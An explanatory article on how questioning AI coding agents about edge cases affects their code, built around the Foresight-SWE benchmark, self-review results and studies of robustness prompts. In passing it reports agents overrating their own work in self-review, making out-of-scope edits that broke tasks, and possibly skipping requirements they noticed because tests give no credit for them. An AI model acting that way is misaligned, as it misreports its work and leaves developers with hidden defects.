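# Asking AI coding assistants about edge cases: what it improves and what it misses

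## What it means to question a coding assistant

An AI coding assistant is a program that writes and changes software in response to requests in ordinary language. It generates code using a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. Developers usually follow up on the first result with questions such as "what if the file is missing?", "are you sure?" or "what have you missed?", and the assistant replies, often with a new version of the code. Many of these questions are about edge cases, which are unusual inputs or situations, such as an empty list, a duplicate record or a timeout, in which code may fail.

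The first GitHub Copilot, in 2021, only completed the code that a developer was typing. With a chat assistant, the developer describes what the code should do, receives a draft and replies to it. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it marks the task finished. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sells an agent called Claude Code, and its *How Claude Code works* divides the loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. When a developer tells the agent to fix failing tests, it runs the tests, reads the error messages, finds and edits the relevant files, and runs the tests again. The developer then reviews the work and writes the next message.

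A chat model without tools can answer "does this work?" only by rereading its own code. An agent can also run the code, which gives both the developer and the model new information. But running the code reveals a failure only if someone picks an input that triggers it.

Developers normally work with coding assistants through back-and-forth. Of the 72 developers who answered a survey by Otten, Stalnaker and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting in Practice*, none could consistently finish a task in one exchange. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, sorted 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to assistants inside their code editors. About 25% of the messages asked for changes to existing code, about 6% asked for something new, and only 4% asked the assistant to check code or its output. The 4% figure probably undercounts questions about edge cases, since "what if the list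 is empty?" could easily have been given another label. Two thirds of the projects had a single contributor, so larger teams may behave differently.

### An average of nothing

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an assistant for a JavaScript function that averages a product's ratings, which run from 0 to 10. The assistant writes this:

```javascript
function average(ratings) {
  let sum = 0;
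  for (const r of ratings) {
    sum += r;
  }
  return sum / ratings.length;
}
```

For the ratings 8, 9 and 7, the function correctly returns 8. A new product has no ratings, so the sum and length are both 0, and the last line divides zero by zero. Some languages stop with an error. JavaScript returns a special value, NaN, short for "not a number", and the program continues. Any arithmetic with NaN gives NaN, and any check like "is it less than 5?" is false. A rule that hides products with an average below 5 would therefore not hide this one, and a customer might read that it has "NaN stars". Aalto University's course page *Implementing, Debugging, and Refactoring with AI* uses nearly the same function to argue that developers should treat an assistant's code as a candidate.

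One reason a capable model would leave that hole is that the request described only lists with ratings in them. In *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing*, Nam, Omran and colleagues (2025) studied an editing tool inside Google where a typical request was about fifteen words or fewer. They examined what was missing from 72 requests that had led to unsatisfactory edits. In 28 of them, the missing information concerned how to carry out the change, a category that includes the handling of edge cases. They note that when a request leaves several ways open, the model may produce the most probable one. For an average, that is most likely the textbook formula. Among the developers surveyed by Otten and colleagues who use AI to generate code, only 39% often state what error handling they expect.

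The other reason is that, according to Anthropic's *Best practices*, Claude stops when the work "looks done", which is its only signal unless it has a check it can run. The averaging function looks done, but it lacks a line that would matter only in unusual cases. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) compared AI-written code with human-written versions and sorted the missing lines into types: checks for null (a value that means "nothing here"), numbers outside their range, particular special values, and true-or-false settings that record a program's state.

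### Correct, robust, and who decides

Whether the function is wrong depends on its specification, the statement of what the code must do. Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software* distinguishes correctness, the ability to do the job according to the specification, from robustness, the ability to handle abnormal situations. If the specification reads "return the average of the ratings", the function is correct for every list that has an average. An empty list has none, and the specification doesn't cover that case, so the NaN is a failure of robustness.

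The line between the two moves as soon as somebody writes the missing sentence. Add "for an empty list, return null" to the specification, and the same NaN is plainly incorrect. But that sentence could have read differently, and established software disagrees about it:

- The averaging function in Python's *statistics* module raises an error on empty data.
- PostgreSQL, a database system, returns null for the average of no rows, and it offers a separate function for people who would rather have a zero.
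- A standard averaging routine in OpenJDK, the open-source edition of Java, returns 0.

All three are defensible, but they affect the shop differently. Returning 0 makes a new product look like the worst one on sale. Returning null lets the page show "no ratings yet", provided that its author remembers to check for null. An error makes the problem hard to overlook, but may crash the page. A fourth option is to leave the function as it is and declare a precondition, a requirement that the caller must meet before using the function. In the contract approach that Eiffel Software promotes, a routine doesn't have to produce any particular result if the caller breaks its precondition. The shop's page would then have to check for an empty list itself, and the function would be correct without a check.

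A model that adds a check also makes a choice for the shop. For larger features, Anthropic suggests having the agent question the developer, including about edge cases, before it writes any code.

### How tests put numbers on this

Developers and researchers measure both qualities with tests, which are small pieces of code that call a function with a chosen input and compare the result with an expected one. A test of correctness on ordinary input might call the averaging function on 8, 9 and 7 and expect 8. A test of robustness might call it on an empty list, but someone has to decide first what result to expect.

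Researchers who compare models judge the code with hidden tests, which the models never see. A model that could see the tests could write code that handles only the cases they cover. *SWE-bench* (2023), which takes its tasks from real problem reports on GitHub, divides its tests into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the change and must pass after it, which shows whether the agent did what the task asked. Pass-to-pass tests pass before the change and must still pass afterward. An agent resolves a task only if every test in both groups passes, and its resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves.

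Say the task is to make the averaging function return null for an empty list. The fail-to-pass test calls it on an empty list and expects null. A pass-to-pass test calls it on the ratings 0 and 10 and expects 5. Now imagine an agent that adds the null check and, while it is there, a filter to drop missing ratings. A common JavaScript shortcut for this, `filter(Boolean)`, also drops zeros. The average of 0 and 10 becomes 10, the pass-to-pass test fails, and the task counts as unresolved even though the agent did what the developer asked. A change that breaks something that worked before is a regression. (The categories in *SWE-bench* are narrower: there "Regression" means that the agent broke old behaviour and also achieved nothing new, while the case above is "Breaking Resolved".)

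A resolve rate depends on tests that can be too lenient or too strict. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) manually compares AI and human versions of 212 changes to open-source projects, and warns that failures may go unnoticed because the test suites lack the relevant cases. The averaging function, for example, would pass any suite that doesn't include an empty list. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of problems that models often failed in a hand-checked version of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected working solutions.

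### Five ways to press on the function

A developer who distrusts the averaging function, or the assistant in general, can respond in several ways, which differ mostly in how much the developer tells the model.

A *standing instruction* is a general demand made before any code exists, such as "write robust code and handle edge cases". Claude Code users can keep one in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads at the start of every session. The developer is telling the model that extra checks are welcome, even if they make the code longer, but the model has to work out which checks to add and what result each should give. It may add a test for an empty list and return 0, or it may guard against inputs that this shop never produces. The same file could contain "Functions that receive an empty list return null", but that sentence is part of a specification because it names both the case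 and the result.

With an *open request* the developer asks for edge cases without naming any: "what have I missed?" Anthropic recommends this to users who want better tests. The request gives the model no new facts about the code, but it changes the task to searching the draft for problems. In the averaging function, the model could find that an empty list or a list with one missing rating gives NaN, and that a null in place of the list crashes the function. If the ratings arrive as text, JavaScript joins them instead of adding them, so the average of "8" and "9" comes out as 44.5. All of these problems are real, but whether they matter depends on where the shop's ratings come from. An agent can read that part of the project, while a chat assistant has only what the developer pasted in. Anthropic also cautions that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some, even in sound work.

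"What happens if the list is empty?" is a *named-case question*. The developer has already found the edge case, so the model only has to trace one input through a few lines until it reaches zero divided by zero. The question gives the model much more information than the open request does, but it still doesn't specify the desired result. The model might explain that the function returns NaN and change nothing, or it might add a check and choose one of the defensible results. Developers can only ask this kind of question about cases that somebody has already thought of.

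An *empty challenge*, such as "are you sure?", expresses doubt without giving a reason. It can be informative between colleagues, because the person asking has often spotted something. But a developer can type it out of habit after any answer, good or bad. The model then has the same request and code as before, plus a hint of doubt that may mean nothing. It might recheck the function and notice the empty list case, but it might also leave the function unchanged or alter a part that was fine. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* recommends a similar challenge, "Prove to me this works", along with an instruction to compare the program's behavior before and after the change. That instruction helps because the agent has to run something and gets evidence back.

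The last approach is to repeat *"improve this"* without saying whether the problem is bugs, speed or style. On the averaging function, the first round might shrink the loop to one line, the second add comments, and the third add an option for rounding. Nothing in the request directs the assistant to the empty list. Each round also rewrites code that already worked, so it could introduce a mistake like the filter that drops zeros. Aalto University advises developers to say what should improve and what must stay the same, which also gives them something to check the result against.

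### Unable to fix it, or unaware of it

An open request, an empty challenge and a call for improvement all ask the model to search again but give it almost no new facts. They may still work, because a model's output varies between attempts and a finished draft is easier to examine than an idea. If the model has the information it needs to spot the empty list but didn't use it the first time, a second pass could be enough.

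So a lot depends on why the check was missing. One possibility is that the model lacks the skill to repair the fault. The other is that it could repair the fault easily but never noticed it. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, put the same alternative to coding agents in terms of implementation and identification. For the averaging function lack of skill is hard to believe, since the repair is a single line:

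```javascript
if (ratings.length === 0) return null;
```

A model that mishandles a timeout halfway through a payment may have missed the danger, or it may have recognized the danger and written a poor remedy. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by describing the fault to the model in one run and withholding the description in another. A model that succeeds only with the description was missing the fault, and one that fails both times probably lacks the skill to fix it.

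A model can also fail on the empty list for a reason that neither explanation covers. It may identify the case and be able to handle it, but have no information about which result the shop wants. Hidden tests accept only one result, so unless the task specifies it, a model that returns 0 where the test expects null fails in the same way as a model that overlooked the empty list.

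## Asking agents to look for edge cases: the Foresight-SWE experiment

In November 2026, Patel and colleagues collected 212 defects that developers had overlooked in open-source projects, and named the collection Foresight-SWE. In each case, reviewers accepted a change that introduced the defect, and someone had to fix it later. The researchers gave the original tasks to coding agents and checked whether the agents' code had the same defect. In other runs, they described the defect to the agent, or asked it to look for edge cases without saying which.

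### How Pytest lost sight of conda

Pytest runs the tests of Python projects. It searches a project's folders for test files but should skip virtual environments, which are folders that hold a project's own copies of the libraries it uses, because those libraries often include their own tests. Until 2024, pytest recognized a virtual environment by its activation script, which it looked for in one place on Windows and another on Unix. In a pytest issue, a developer pointed out that one build of Python, mingw, uses the Unix layout on Windows too, so pytest searched the environment and tried to collect its tests. A contributor changed pytest to check instead for `pyvenv.cfg`, a marker file that Python's standard tool writes into the environments it creates. The change was merged on 28 June 2024 (pytest, 2024).

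Conda, a package manager popular in scientific computing, also creates environments, but it did not write that file. As a result, Pytest now collected test files from the packages installed in conda environments. On 23 July a commenter in the same thread asked for a reversal because the change was "basically breaking pytest support in conda environments", and the maintainers had a fix almost immediately. In the notes to the fix, GitHub's *explicitly detect conda envs* (2024), they explain that Pytest had earlier detected conda only by accident, because it checked for too many files. The old function did not mention conda, so reading it would not have alerted the contributor to the problem. To foresee it, a developer or an agent had to know, or think to find out, how tools other than Python's own lay out an environment.

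### From 11,609 pairs to 212

To find more cases like this, Patel and colleagues searched the history of popular projects for pairs of pull requests in which the second repaired a defect introduced by the first. Sometimes a maintainer had identified the first by writing "introduced in" followed by its number. Usually nobody had, so they used SZZ, a method from 2005 that takes the lines a repair deletes or rewrites, finds the earlier pull request that last changed each one, and selects the pull request that accounts for the most lines. Together, the two methods gave 11,609 candidate pairs from 35 repositories (a repository is a project's code with its history).

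SZZ often identifies the wrong change as the source of a bug, since the last person to touch a line may only have moved it to another file. To measure how often, the researchers took 376 bug fixes for which a maintainer had named the change that caused the bug. SZZ gave no answer for 114 of these and a wrong one for 90 of the other 262. Language models then judged each attribution and rejected 77 of the 90 wrong ones, along with 18 right ones, so about 8% of the remaining attributions were wrong. A co-author who had not helped to build the benchmark also checked a tenth of the instances and found a genuine pair in 90.9% of them.

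Other filters were meant to keep the tasks fair. The judges dropped pairs in which the later pull request added a feature, tidied the code or changed a deliberate decision after complaints, because no agent could have foreseen those changes. They also looked for tests that required something nobody could guess, such as the exact wording of an error message.

The team then rebuilt each project as it stood before and after both pull requests and ran the tests. The repair's tests had to fail right after the original change, confirming that the defect already existed, and pass after the repair. Only 815 pairs qualified. For each one, a language model wrote a description of the original task, and further checks rejected any description that dictated the flawed approach or revealed the edge case. The team drew 212 of the remaining 492 pairs for the benchmark.

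Python accounts for 115 of the defects, JavaScript for 48, TypeScript for 28 and Go for 21. Half of the defects went unrepaired for at least 88 days. The median repair edited 15 lines, compared with 99 for the median original change, and a language model estimated that 125 of the repairs would take a developer less than 15 minutes.

### What the score counts

The agent gets the project as it was before the original change and a description of that change, but no hint of what came later. The resolve rate is measured as in *SWE-bench*, using the original change's tests. A resolved task also counts toward the foresight resolve rate if the agent's code passes all the fail-to-pass tests that came with the later repair.

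In the Pytest task, an agent that checks only for the marker file, as the contributor did, passes the tests for that file but fails the ones for conda, so it resolves the task without foresight. An agent that also recognizes conda counts toward both the resolve rate and the foresight resolve rate. An agent that recognizes conda but breaks another part of Pytest counts toward neither, so the foresight resolve rate can never exceed the resolve rate. A separate anticipation score measures partial success as the average fraction of the repair's tests that an agent passes, whether or not it completed the original task.

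### Eleven models

OpenAI's models ran in Codex, its coding agent, and Anthropic's ran in Claude Code. Six open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, ran in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that lets a model run terminal commands. On average, the eleven models resolved 60.7% of the tasks, but their foresight resolve rate was 14.8%, or about 31 of the 212 tasks.

Three weaker Qwen models, with resolve rates between 18% and 26%, lower both averages, but the gap between resolve rate and foresight resolve rate is just as clear among the stronger models. Qwen3.8 Flash Next had the highest resolve rate, 92.0%, and a foresight resolve rate of 20.8%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest foresight resolve rate, 24.5%, and a resolve rate of 77.8%. Across the eleven models, roughly three out of four completed tasks still contained the defect that a maintainer would later have to repair.

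Doing well on the stated task did not mean a model did well on the unstated part. GLM-5.3 Flash resolved 80.7% of the tasks but had the lowest anticipation score of all, 19.6%, while Qwen3.5-27B resolved 18.4% and scored 26.0%. I would not conclude from these scores that the weaker model is more imaginative.

An agent that fails to make the requested change leaves the old behavior in place, and for some defects the repair's tests may check for exactly that behavior. The foresight resolve rate does not count these accidental passes.

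All eleven models failed one task in which the edge case takes a single line to fix. The task involved a Python library that builds classes from fields a developer declares. The library checked the order of the fields before passing them to a function supplied by the user, and the agent had to swap those steps. Users often write that function as a generator, which produces its values one at a time and can be read only once. After the swap, the order check uses up the values and leaves none for the next step. The fix is to store them in a tuple, a fixed list that can be read repeatedly. The new order works for any function that returns an ordinary list, so an agent had to know how people use the library to see the problem.

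In 129 of the 212 tasks the defect is silent, meaning that the program runs but gives a wrong result, as the averaging function does when it returns NaN. The models' foresight resolve rate was 12.5% on silent defects and 18.5% on those that raise an error. The tasks with silent defects were slightly harder, with an average resolve rate of 58.9% against 63.4%, but that explains only part of the difference. In the tasks they completed, the models avoided about 21% of the silent defects and 29% of those that raise an error. Repair difficulty mattered more, with the foresight resolve rate falling to 2.1% on the 35 defects that take more than an hour to repair.

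### Telling the agent what is wrong

To find out whether the agents couldn't fix the defects or hadn't noticed them, Patel and colleagues gave five of the models a description of each defect and the code as it stood just before the maintainers repaired it. The models fixed 91.2% of the defects on average. On the original tasks, without those descriptions, their foresight resolve rate was 19.9%.

The comparison slightly favors the informed agents, because they only had to make a small repair, while the others also had to complete a larger task. The anticipation score ignores whether the original task works, so it is fairer to compare with 91.2%. It was 27.6% for these five models, so most of the gap remains, and lack of skill can't explain it.

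Agents may miss an unstated requirement because they don't notice it, but they may also recognize it and skip it anyway. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, suggests this second explanation, since training on tests gives no credit for untested behavior and the software around the model often tells it to make minimal changes. A description of the defect would solve either problem, because it both informs the agent of the defect and gives it permission to fix it.

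In two other benchmarks, by contrast, agents are told to look for bugs. In *Active-SWE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives the names of the files to review and a general request to find and fix what is wrong. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fixed the recorded bugs in 20.0% of the tasks. On a subset of the tasks, three models solved 57% to 59% with a bug report and 17% to 26% without one.

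Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-sweep*, withheld even the file names. They found versions of 100 projects in which many bugs existed at the same time, 4,068 in all, and asked agents to find and fix as many as possible. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 4.7%. (Patel and colleagues cite 9.5%, from an earlier preprint.) That is a severe test: a repair counts only if the project's whole original test suite still passes, so one careless edit can cost the agent every repair in the project. Bugs that nobody ever reported earn nothing. But in 20 of the projects Lieret and colleagues also varied how much they told the agent, and that part of the work bears directly on what a developer's question can do:

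| What the agent receives | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Names of the files that need repair | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| The lines that need repair | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| The original bug reports | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Bug reports and lines | 78.1% | 43.8% |
| Bug reports and lines, one run per bug | 87.3% | 82.9% |

When agents were shown the exact lines at fault, they still left four out of five bugs in place. When Sol was told what goes wrong but not where, it fixed three quarters of them. Sol also missed faults in code it had opened on its own. 140 steps into its runs, it had opened 18.5% of the files that needed a repair and had fully repaired 1.7%.

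This suggests that asking an agent to "look again at this function" helps a developer much less than describing the failure. A named-case question such as "what happens in a conda environment?" falls in between. It specifies the situation, but a bug report usually adds what went wrong and what should have happened, so 75% and 91% are closer to an upper limit for such questions than to an estimate. With a good report, finding the relevant code is rarely the obstacle any more. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), where each task starts from a described problem, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%.

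Narrowing the search helps a little even when nobody knows what the failure is. Li and colleagues had GLM-5.2 review two small projects with ten known bugs each. When asked to review each project as a whole, it fixed none. When it reviewed a couple of files at a time until it had covered everything, it fixed two bugs in one project and one in the other. The numbers are tiny, but narrowing the search takes little effort. Agents do better when they can use the program as well as read it. In *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each request names an area of a running application, such as board sharing, and asks the agent to find its issues. The best of 15 agents passed 59.0% of the tasks.

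### Asking without telling

Developers can ask an agent to look for edge cases without knowing of a specific defect. Patel and colleagues tested two ways of asking on three models.

The proactive prompt is a paragraph at the end of the task description. It warns the agent that the description may not cover every edge case and asks it to forecast those its code may miss or create. Before starting, while working and again before submitting, the agent should check how other code calls the part being changed, what the neighboring code already handles, and which inputs the description doesn't mention. It should test its ideas with a throwaway script and stay within the requested behavior, without hardening unrelated code. The request is open-ended, but it gives far more guidance than a standing instruction to write robust code, and experiments with such instructions are a separate matter.

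Self-review comes after the agent has submitted its work. The same agent runs the review command built into Codex or Claude Code, inspects its own change and repairs whatever it finds. A last setting combines the prompt and the review. In the table, the changes are in percentage points against the same model without either:

| Model | Setting | Resolve rate | Change | Foresight resolve rate | Change |
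|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Baseline | 84.43% | | 18.40% | |
| | Proactive prompt | 82.55% | −1.88 | 31.60% | +13.20 |
| | Self-review | 69.81% | −14.62 | 24.06% | +5.66 |
| | Both | 70.28% | −14.15 | 32.55% | +14.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Baseline | 77.83% | | 24.53% | |
| | Proactive prompt | 75.47% | −2.36 | 32.55% | +8.02 |
| | Self-review | 68.40% | −9.43 | 35.85% | +11.32 |
| | Both | 64.62% | −13.21 | 35.85% | +11.32 |
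| Claude Sonnet 5 | Baseline | 59.91% | | 16.98% | |
| | Proactive prompt | 44.81% | −15.10 | 13.68% | −3.30 |
| | Self-review | 57.08% | −2.83 | 18.40% | +1.42 |
| | Both | 42.45% | −17.46 | 14.15% | −2.83 |

With the proactive prompt, the number of tasks that Sol left both complete and free of the later defect rose from 39 to 67 out of 212. The number it resolved fell from 179 to 175. The gain outweighs the loss, which is small and could be chance, since the table gives a single figure for each setting and no range. The prompt contained no facts about the code, so whatever Sol needed for the 28 additional tasks was already in the repository or the model, but Sol used it only when asked.

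Sonnet 5, by contrast, did worse with the prompt, resolving 32 fewer tasks and losing 7 of its 36 foreseen defects. Its anticipation score rose slightly, from 28.8% to 31.9%, so it seems to have handled a few more edge cases while breaking or abandoning many more tasks. The cause is unclear, but the prompt asks for extra work at three stages, and Sonnet 5 may have needed more steps than the Claude runs allowed, with their limits of 250 turns, 90 minutes and $5 each. Developers using a smaller model can't assume that a prompt that works on a larger one will help.

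Self-review reduced the number of resolved tasks more for the two stronger models. With it, Sol foresaw 12 more defects but resolved 31 fewer tasks. The result for Opus 5 is harder to judge, because it foresaw 24 more defects and resolved 20 fewer tasks. It completed 165 tasks without the review, 113 of which contained the later defect, and 145 with the review, 69 of which contained it. Whether that is an improvement depends on how soon someone notices the 20 additional failures. If the agent broke something that the project's tests cover, the developer finds out the same day, whereas the hidden defects in this collection typically took about three months to be discovered. But a failed task can also mean that the new feature does the wrong thing and no existing test catches it. The resolve rate doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

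Adding the prompt to the review raised Opus 5's anticipation score again, from 46.4% to 53.0%, but its foresight resolve rate did not change. The gains in anticipation came on tasks that it no longer completed. Its best foresight resolve rate, 35.8%, was far below the 91.5% it reached when told about the defect.

The paper's introduction does not match this table. Patel and colleagues state there that popular code review skills do not increase the foresight resolve rate, but their figures show that the built-in review commands increased it for all three models and lowered the resolve rate for all three. They also credit proactive prompting with a gain of 11.32 points for Opus 5, but that was the gain from self-review, and prompting gave 8.02 points. Their results section describes the review commands correctly, so the table is the better guide.

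### A connection that should have closed

One task shows how an agent can foresee a defect and still fail. It comes from aiohttp, a Python library for sending and receiving web requests, which keeps a pool of open connections to reuse. Releasing a connection returns it to the pool, while closing it shuts it down permanently. The original change fixed a bug in which a canceled request could release a secure connection too early. But it also made `close()` run the release code, so a program that tried to close a connection might return it to the pool instead. aiohttp's *Changelog* (2023) lists what looks like the repair in version 3.9.1, released eight days after version 3.9.0.

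Without any extra prompt, Claude Opus 5 took the same approach as the original developer, which resolved the task but reproduced the defect. With the proactive prompt, it kept closing and releasing separate, as the maintainers later did. But it also made extra cleanup changes, even though the prompt had told it to stay within the scope of the request, and those changes caused tests for the original task to fail. The task was therefore unresolved, and the correct forecast did not count toward the foresight resolve rate either. An agent looking for problems in code has more reasons to edit it, and each edit can introduce errors.

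### Why an agent's review of its own work is unreliable

A review helps only if the reviewer can tell good code from bad, and agents are poor at this. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) asked agents whether a given implementation was correct, and they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Earlier models erred toward overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished work on 100 tasks and predicted that 73% of it would succeed, but only 35% did.

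An overconfident model may leave its code unchanged when it reviews it. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a fairly small open model, with about 30 billion parameters, repeatedly audit its own changes on 500 tasks. Between 78% and 85% of the audits left the code as it was. The model solved 184 tasks this way, compared with 189 when it made a single attempt, and used more than four times as many steps.

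The stronger models in Foresight-SWE instead edited too much. Lieret and colleagues saw this too in their long bug hunts, where later edits undid at least one working repair in 42 runs. Repeating a blind request to fix bugs is riskier still. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Mahon (2026) found that it damages correct programs more often than it repairs faulty ones.

Reliable outside feedback helps agents more than checking their work again. When Gupta told agents "that's wrong" after a request that had failed and allowed one round of repair, the share of chains they completed rose from 51% to 59%. The message didn't identify the mistake, but unlike a developer's habitual doubt, it was sent only when there was one.

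### What the benchmark leaves out

Each task in Foresight-SWE has one known later defect, and agents are scored only on whether they avoid it. An agent could avoid that defect and introduce another that no test covers, or prevent other failures and get no credit. Opus 5's 24.5% is therefore the share of tasks in which it avoided a particular mistake that a person had made, and the share of its code that is free of defects is unknown.

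The original developers and their reviewers missed all of these defects, or there would have been nothing to repair. The collection is therefore harder than ordinary work, and the human score is zero by construction, so the agents' 14.8% can't show that they foresee less than people do. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. Barnett followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and 5,044 by people in the same open-source projects, and the odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests. Agents and people may have taken on different kinds of work in those projects, and the odds alone don't show whether they did.

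SZZ also can't find a pair when the repair only adds lines, because it works by tracing lines that the repair deleted or rewrote. More than 90% of the collection depends on SZZ. The repair for the averaging function only adds one line, so a case like it would be included only if a maintainer had identified the change that introduced the bug. The benchmark therefore probably contains too few simple missing checks, and agents may well do better on those than on generators and conda environments.

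The score also doesn't penalize needless defensive code, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that guards against every input it can think of will sometimes catch the one that matters, but someone then has to read and maintain all the other guards. The proactive prompt includes an instruction not to harden unrelated code, but the benchmark detects violations only when the extra code breaks a test. Sol may have added needless code in solving some of the 28 tasks it gained.

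### Newer models

The newest of the eleven models are Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 family, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since. The closest evidence on those comes from a security test by Endor Labs, which sells security tools. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* reports separate scores for whether an agent's code works and whether it is secure. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, had pass rates of 82.1% for function and 34.1% for security, the best result the company had seen from any model in Codex. A wide gap between doing the task and avoiding an unwelcome consequence therefore remained in at least one newer generation, though security flaws are only one kind of edge case.

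Endor Labs also found signs in that run that the model was recalling known fixes. Patel and colleagues argue that memory is not a problem for their benchmark, because a model that remembered the later repairs would have scored much higher than 24.5%. This argument holds only while scores stay low. The repairs date from 2021 to 2026 and are public, so a future model that does well on the same 212 tasks may have foreseen the defects or read about them.

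## Standing instructions to write robust code

The proactive prompt in Foresight-SWE directed agents to particular places, such as the code that calls the part they were changing. Standing instructions such as "handle edge cases" or "validate all input" are shorter and vaguer. They contain no facts about the code, so they can help only where the model could already write the missing check but leaves it out by default.

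### Five prompts, each stricter than the last

In February 2026, Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, measured how much such instructions help. They placed them in the system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's request. The baseline told the model that it was a highly skilled code generator and should write a working method from a description. Each later prompt kept everything in the one before and added a rule:

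- *Signature:* follow the stated inputs and output type strictly.
- *Robustness:* handle invalid inputs and runtime problems, with exceptions where appropriate.
- *Reasoning:* think step by step about the method's purpose before writing any code.
- *Edge cases:* "handle sufficient edge cases to pass all potential unit tests".

The tasks came from CoderEval, a set of 230 Java and 230 Python functions with hidden tests. Three of the four models were Qwen2.5-Coder, from Alibaba, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The other was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. All four are small and dated next to the models that developers use now. The models worked without examples, with the same three solved examples every time, or with three examples that resembled the task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved without examples, which is how most developers make requests:

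| Language and model | Baseline | + Signature | + Robustness | + Reasoning | + Edge cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, Qwen 1.5B | 32.61 | 35.65 | 27.39 | 26.96 | 26.52 |
| Java, Qwen 7B | 32.61 | 36.52 | 35.65 | 36.09 | 35.22 |
| Java, Qwen 32B | 37.39 | 37.39 | 41.74 | 42.61 | 39.57 |
| Java, GPT-OSS-20B | 39.57 | 42.17 | 37.83 | 40.43 | 40.00 |
| Python, Qwen 1.5B | 18.70 | 19.13 | 15.22 | 15.65 | 14.78 |
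| Python, Qwen 7B | 19.57 | 20.87 | 20.00 | 20.43 | 22.61 |
| Python, Qwen 32B | 23.91 | 26.52 | 24.35 | 23.91 | 24.35 |
| Python, GPT-OSS-20B | 20.87 | 24.35 | 20.43 | 22.61 | 16.96 |

The strictest prompt had the best score in only one of the eight rows, Qwen 7B on Python. The signature prompt, which doesn't mention robustness, had the best score in six. Adding the robustness rule to it lowered the score in every row except the one for the largest Qwen model on Java.

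Most of these gaps could be chance, since one task is worth 0.43 points and only four of the 32 comparisons with the baseline were statistically significant. Three were drops for the smallest model on Java, which solved 75 tasks with the baseline and 61 with the strictest prompt. The fourth was an improvement for Qwen 32B with the reasoning prompt.

Stricter prompts helped on Java when the request included examples, but often because the examples had lowered the score. Adding three fixed examples to the baseline prompt cut Qwen 32B's score from 37.39% to 6.96%. The strictest prompt raised it to 27.83%, still well below its score without examples. The strictest prompt helped most clearly with GPT-OSS-20B on Java, given similar examples and some randomness in its output. The model's score rose from 27.83% to 44.78%, the best single-attempt result in the study, though the same prompt reached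 42.61% without examples. On Python, no prompt made a significant difference to single attempts.

In one Java setting, where the model had five attempts, the reasoning prompt raised Qwen 32B's success rate from 31.30% to 46.96%. Cheng and Mastropaolo write that the prompt made the code 19 times more likely to be correct, but the 19 is the ratio of tasks gained to tasks lost, which works out at about 38 to 2.

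### The fragile version that passed

A pass rate doesn't show whether an instruction made the code more robust. Cheng and Mastropaolo examine a Java method that Qwen 32B got right with only one of the five prompts. The method had to read everything from a stream, which may deliver its data in pieces, and store it in a buffer in the surrounding class.

The model wrote the same code with the baseline and signature prompts, treating the buffer as the wrong type. With the robustness prompt, its code rejected a missing stream, read the data and closed the stream afterward. But the code also reset a field called `position`, while the official version of the class keeps its place in a field called `pointer`. With the edge-case prompt, the code read in a loop until the stream ended, which is the safest way to read, and then reset a field called `readPointer`.

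The code that passed came from the reasoning prompt and was the same as the robustness version without the line about `position`. It checks how much data is available in the stream, reads once and raises an error if it gets less than expected. On a slow network connection, it could miss most of the data. The tests probably used a stream that delivers everything at once, so they didn't expose this weakness.

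The instructions changed how carefully the model wrote, but it still had to guess a field's name, because the name is specific to the project and a general instruction to write robust code couldn't have included it.

### Counting the missing checks

Li, He and colleagues (2025) measured robustness more directly in *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code* by comparing generated code with human code for the same 230 Java tasks. Their four main models date from 2024 and have 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, so the scores are out of date, but the kind of gap they found is still instructive.

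They counted conditions, meaning the smallest yes-or-no tests in a program, such as `x > 5`. The human versions contained about two each, and the models' versions between 1.39 and 1.78. To compare a generated function with its human counterpart, they used a relative robustness index:

(shared conditions + extra conditions) ÷ conditions in the human version − 1

A negative score means the generated code is less robust. On average, 43.1% of the code that compiled scored below zero, 42.9% scored zero and 14.1% scored above zero.

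The index is cruder than its name suggests. Every condition in the generated code is either shared or extra, so the numerator is just the total number of conditions in that code. Suppose the human version of the averaging function checks for an empty list, while the assistant's draft has no conditions and scores −1. If the assistant adds a pointless check that the product's name isn't blank, the score rises to 0, but the empty list still gives NaN. Li and colleagues also report a better measure, the share of the human conditions that the generated code contained, which was between 42% and 48%. However, a model can also prevent a failure in a way that the human author didn't choose.

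A manual review of 400 of the weaker functions found that about 90% of the faults were missing checks, most often for null. Wrong conditions and missing error handling were much rarer. About 70% of the faults were on the first line of the function, where programmers usually check the input.

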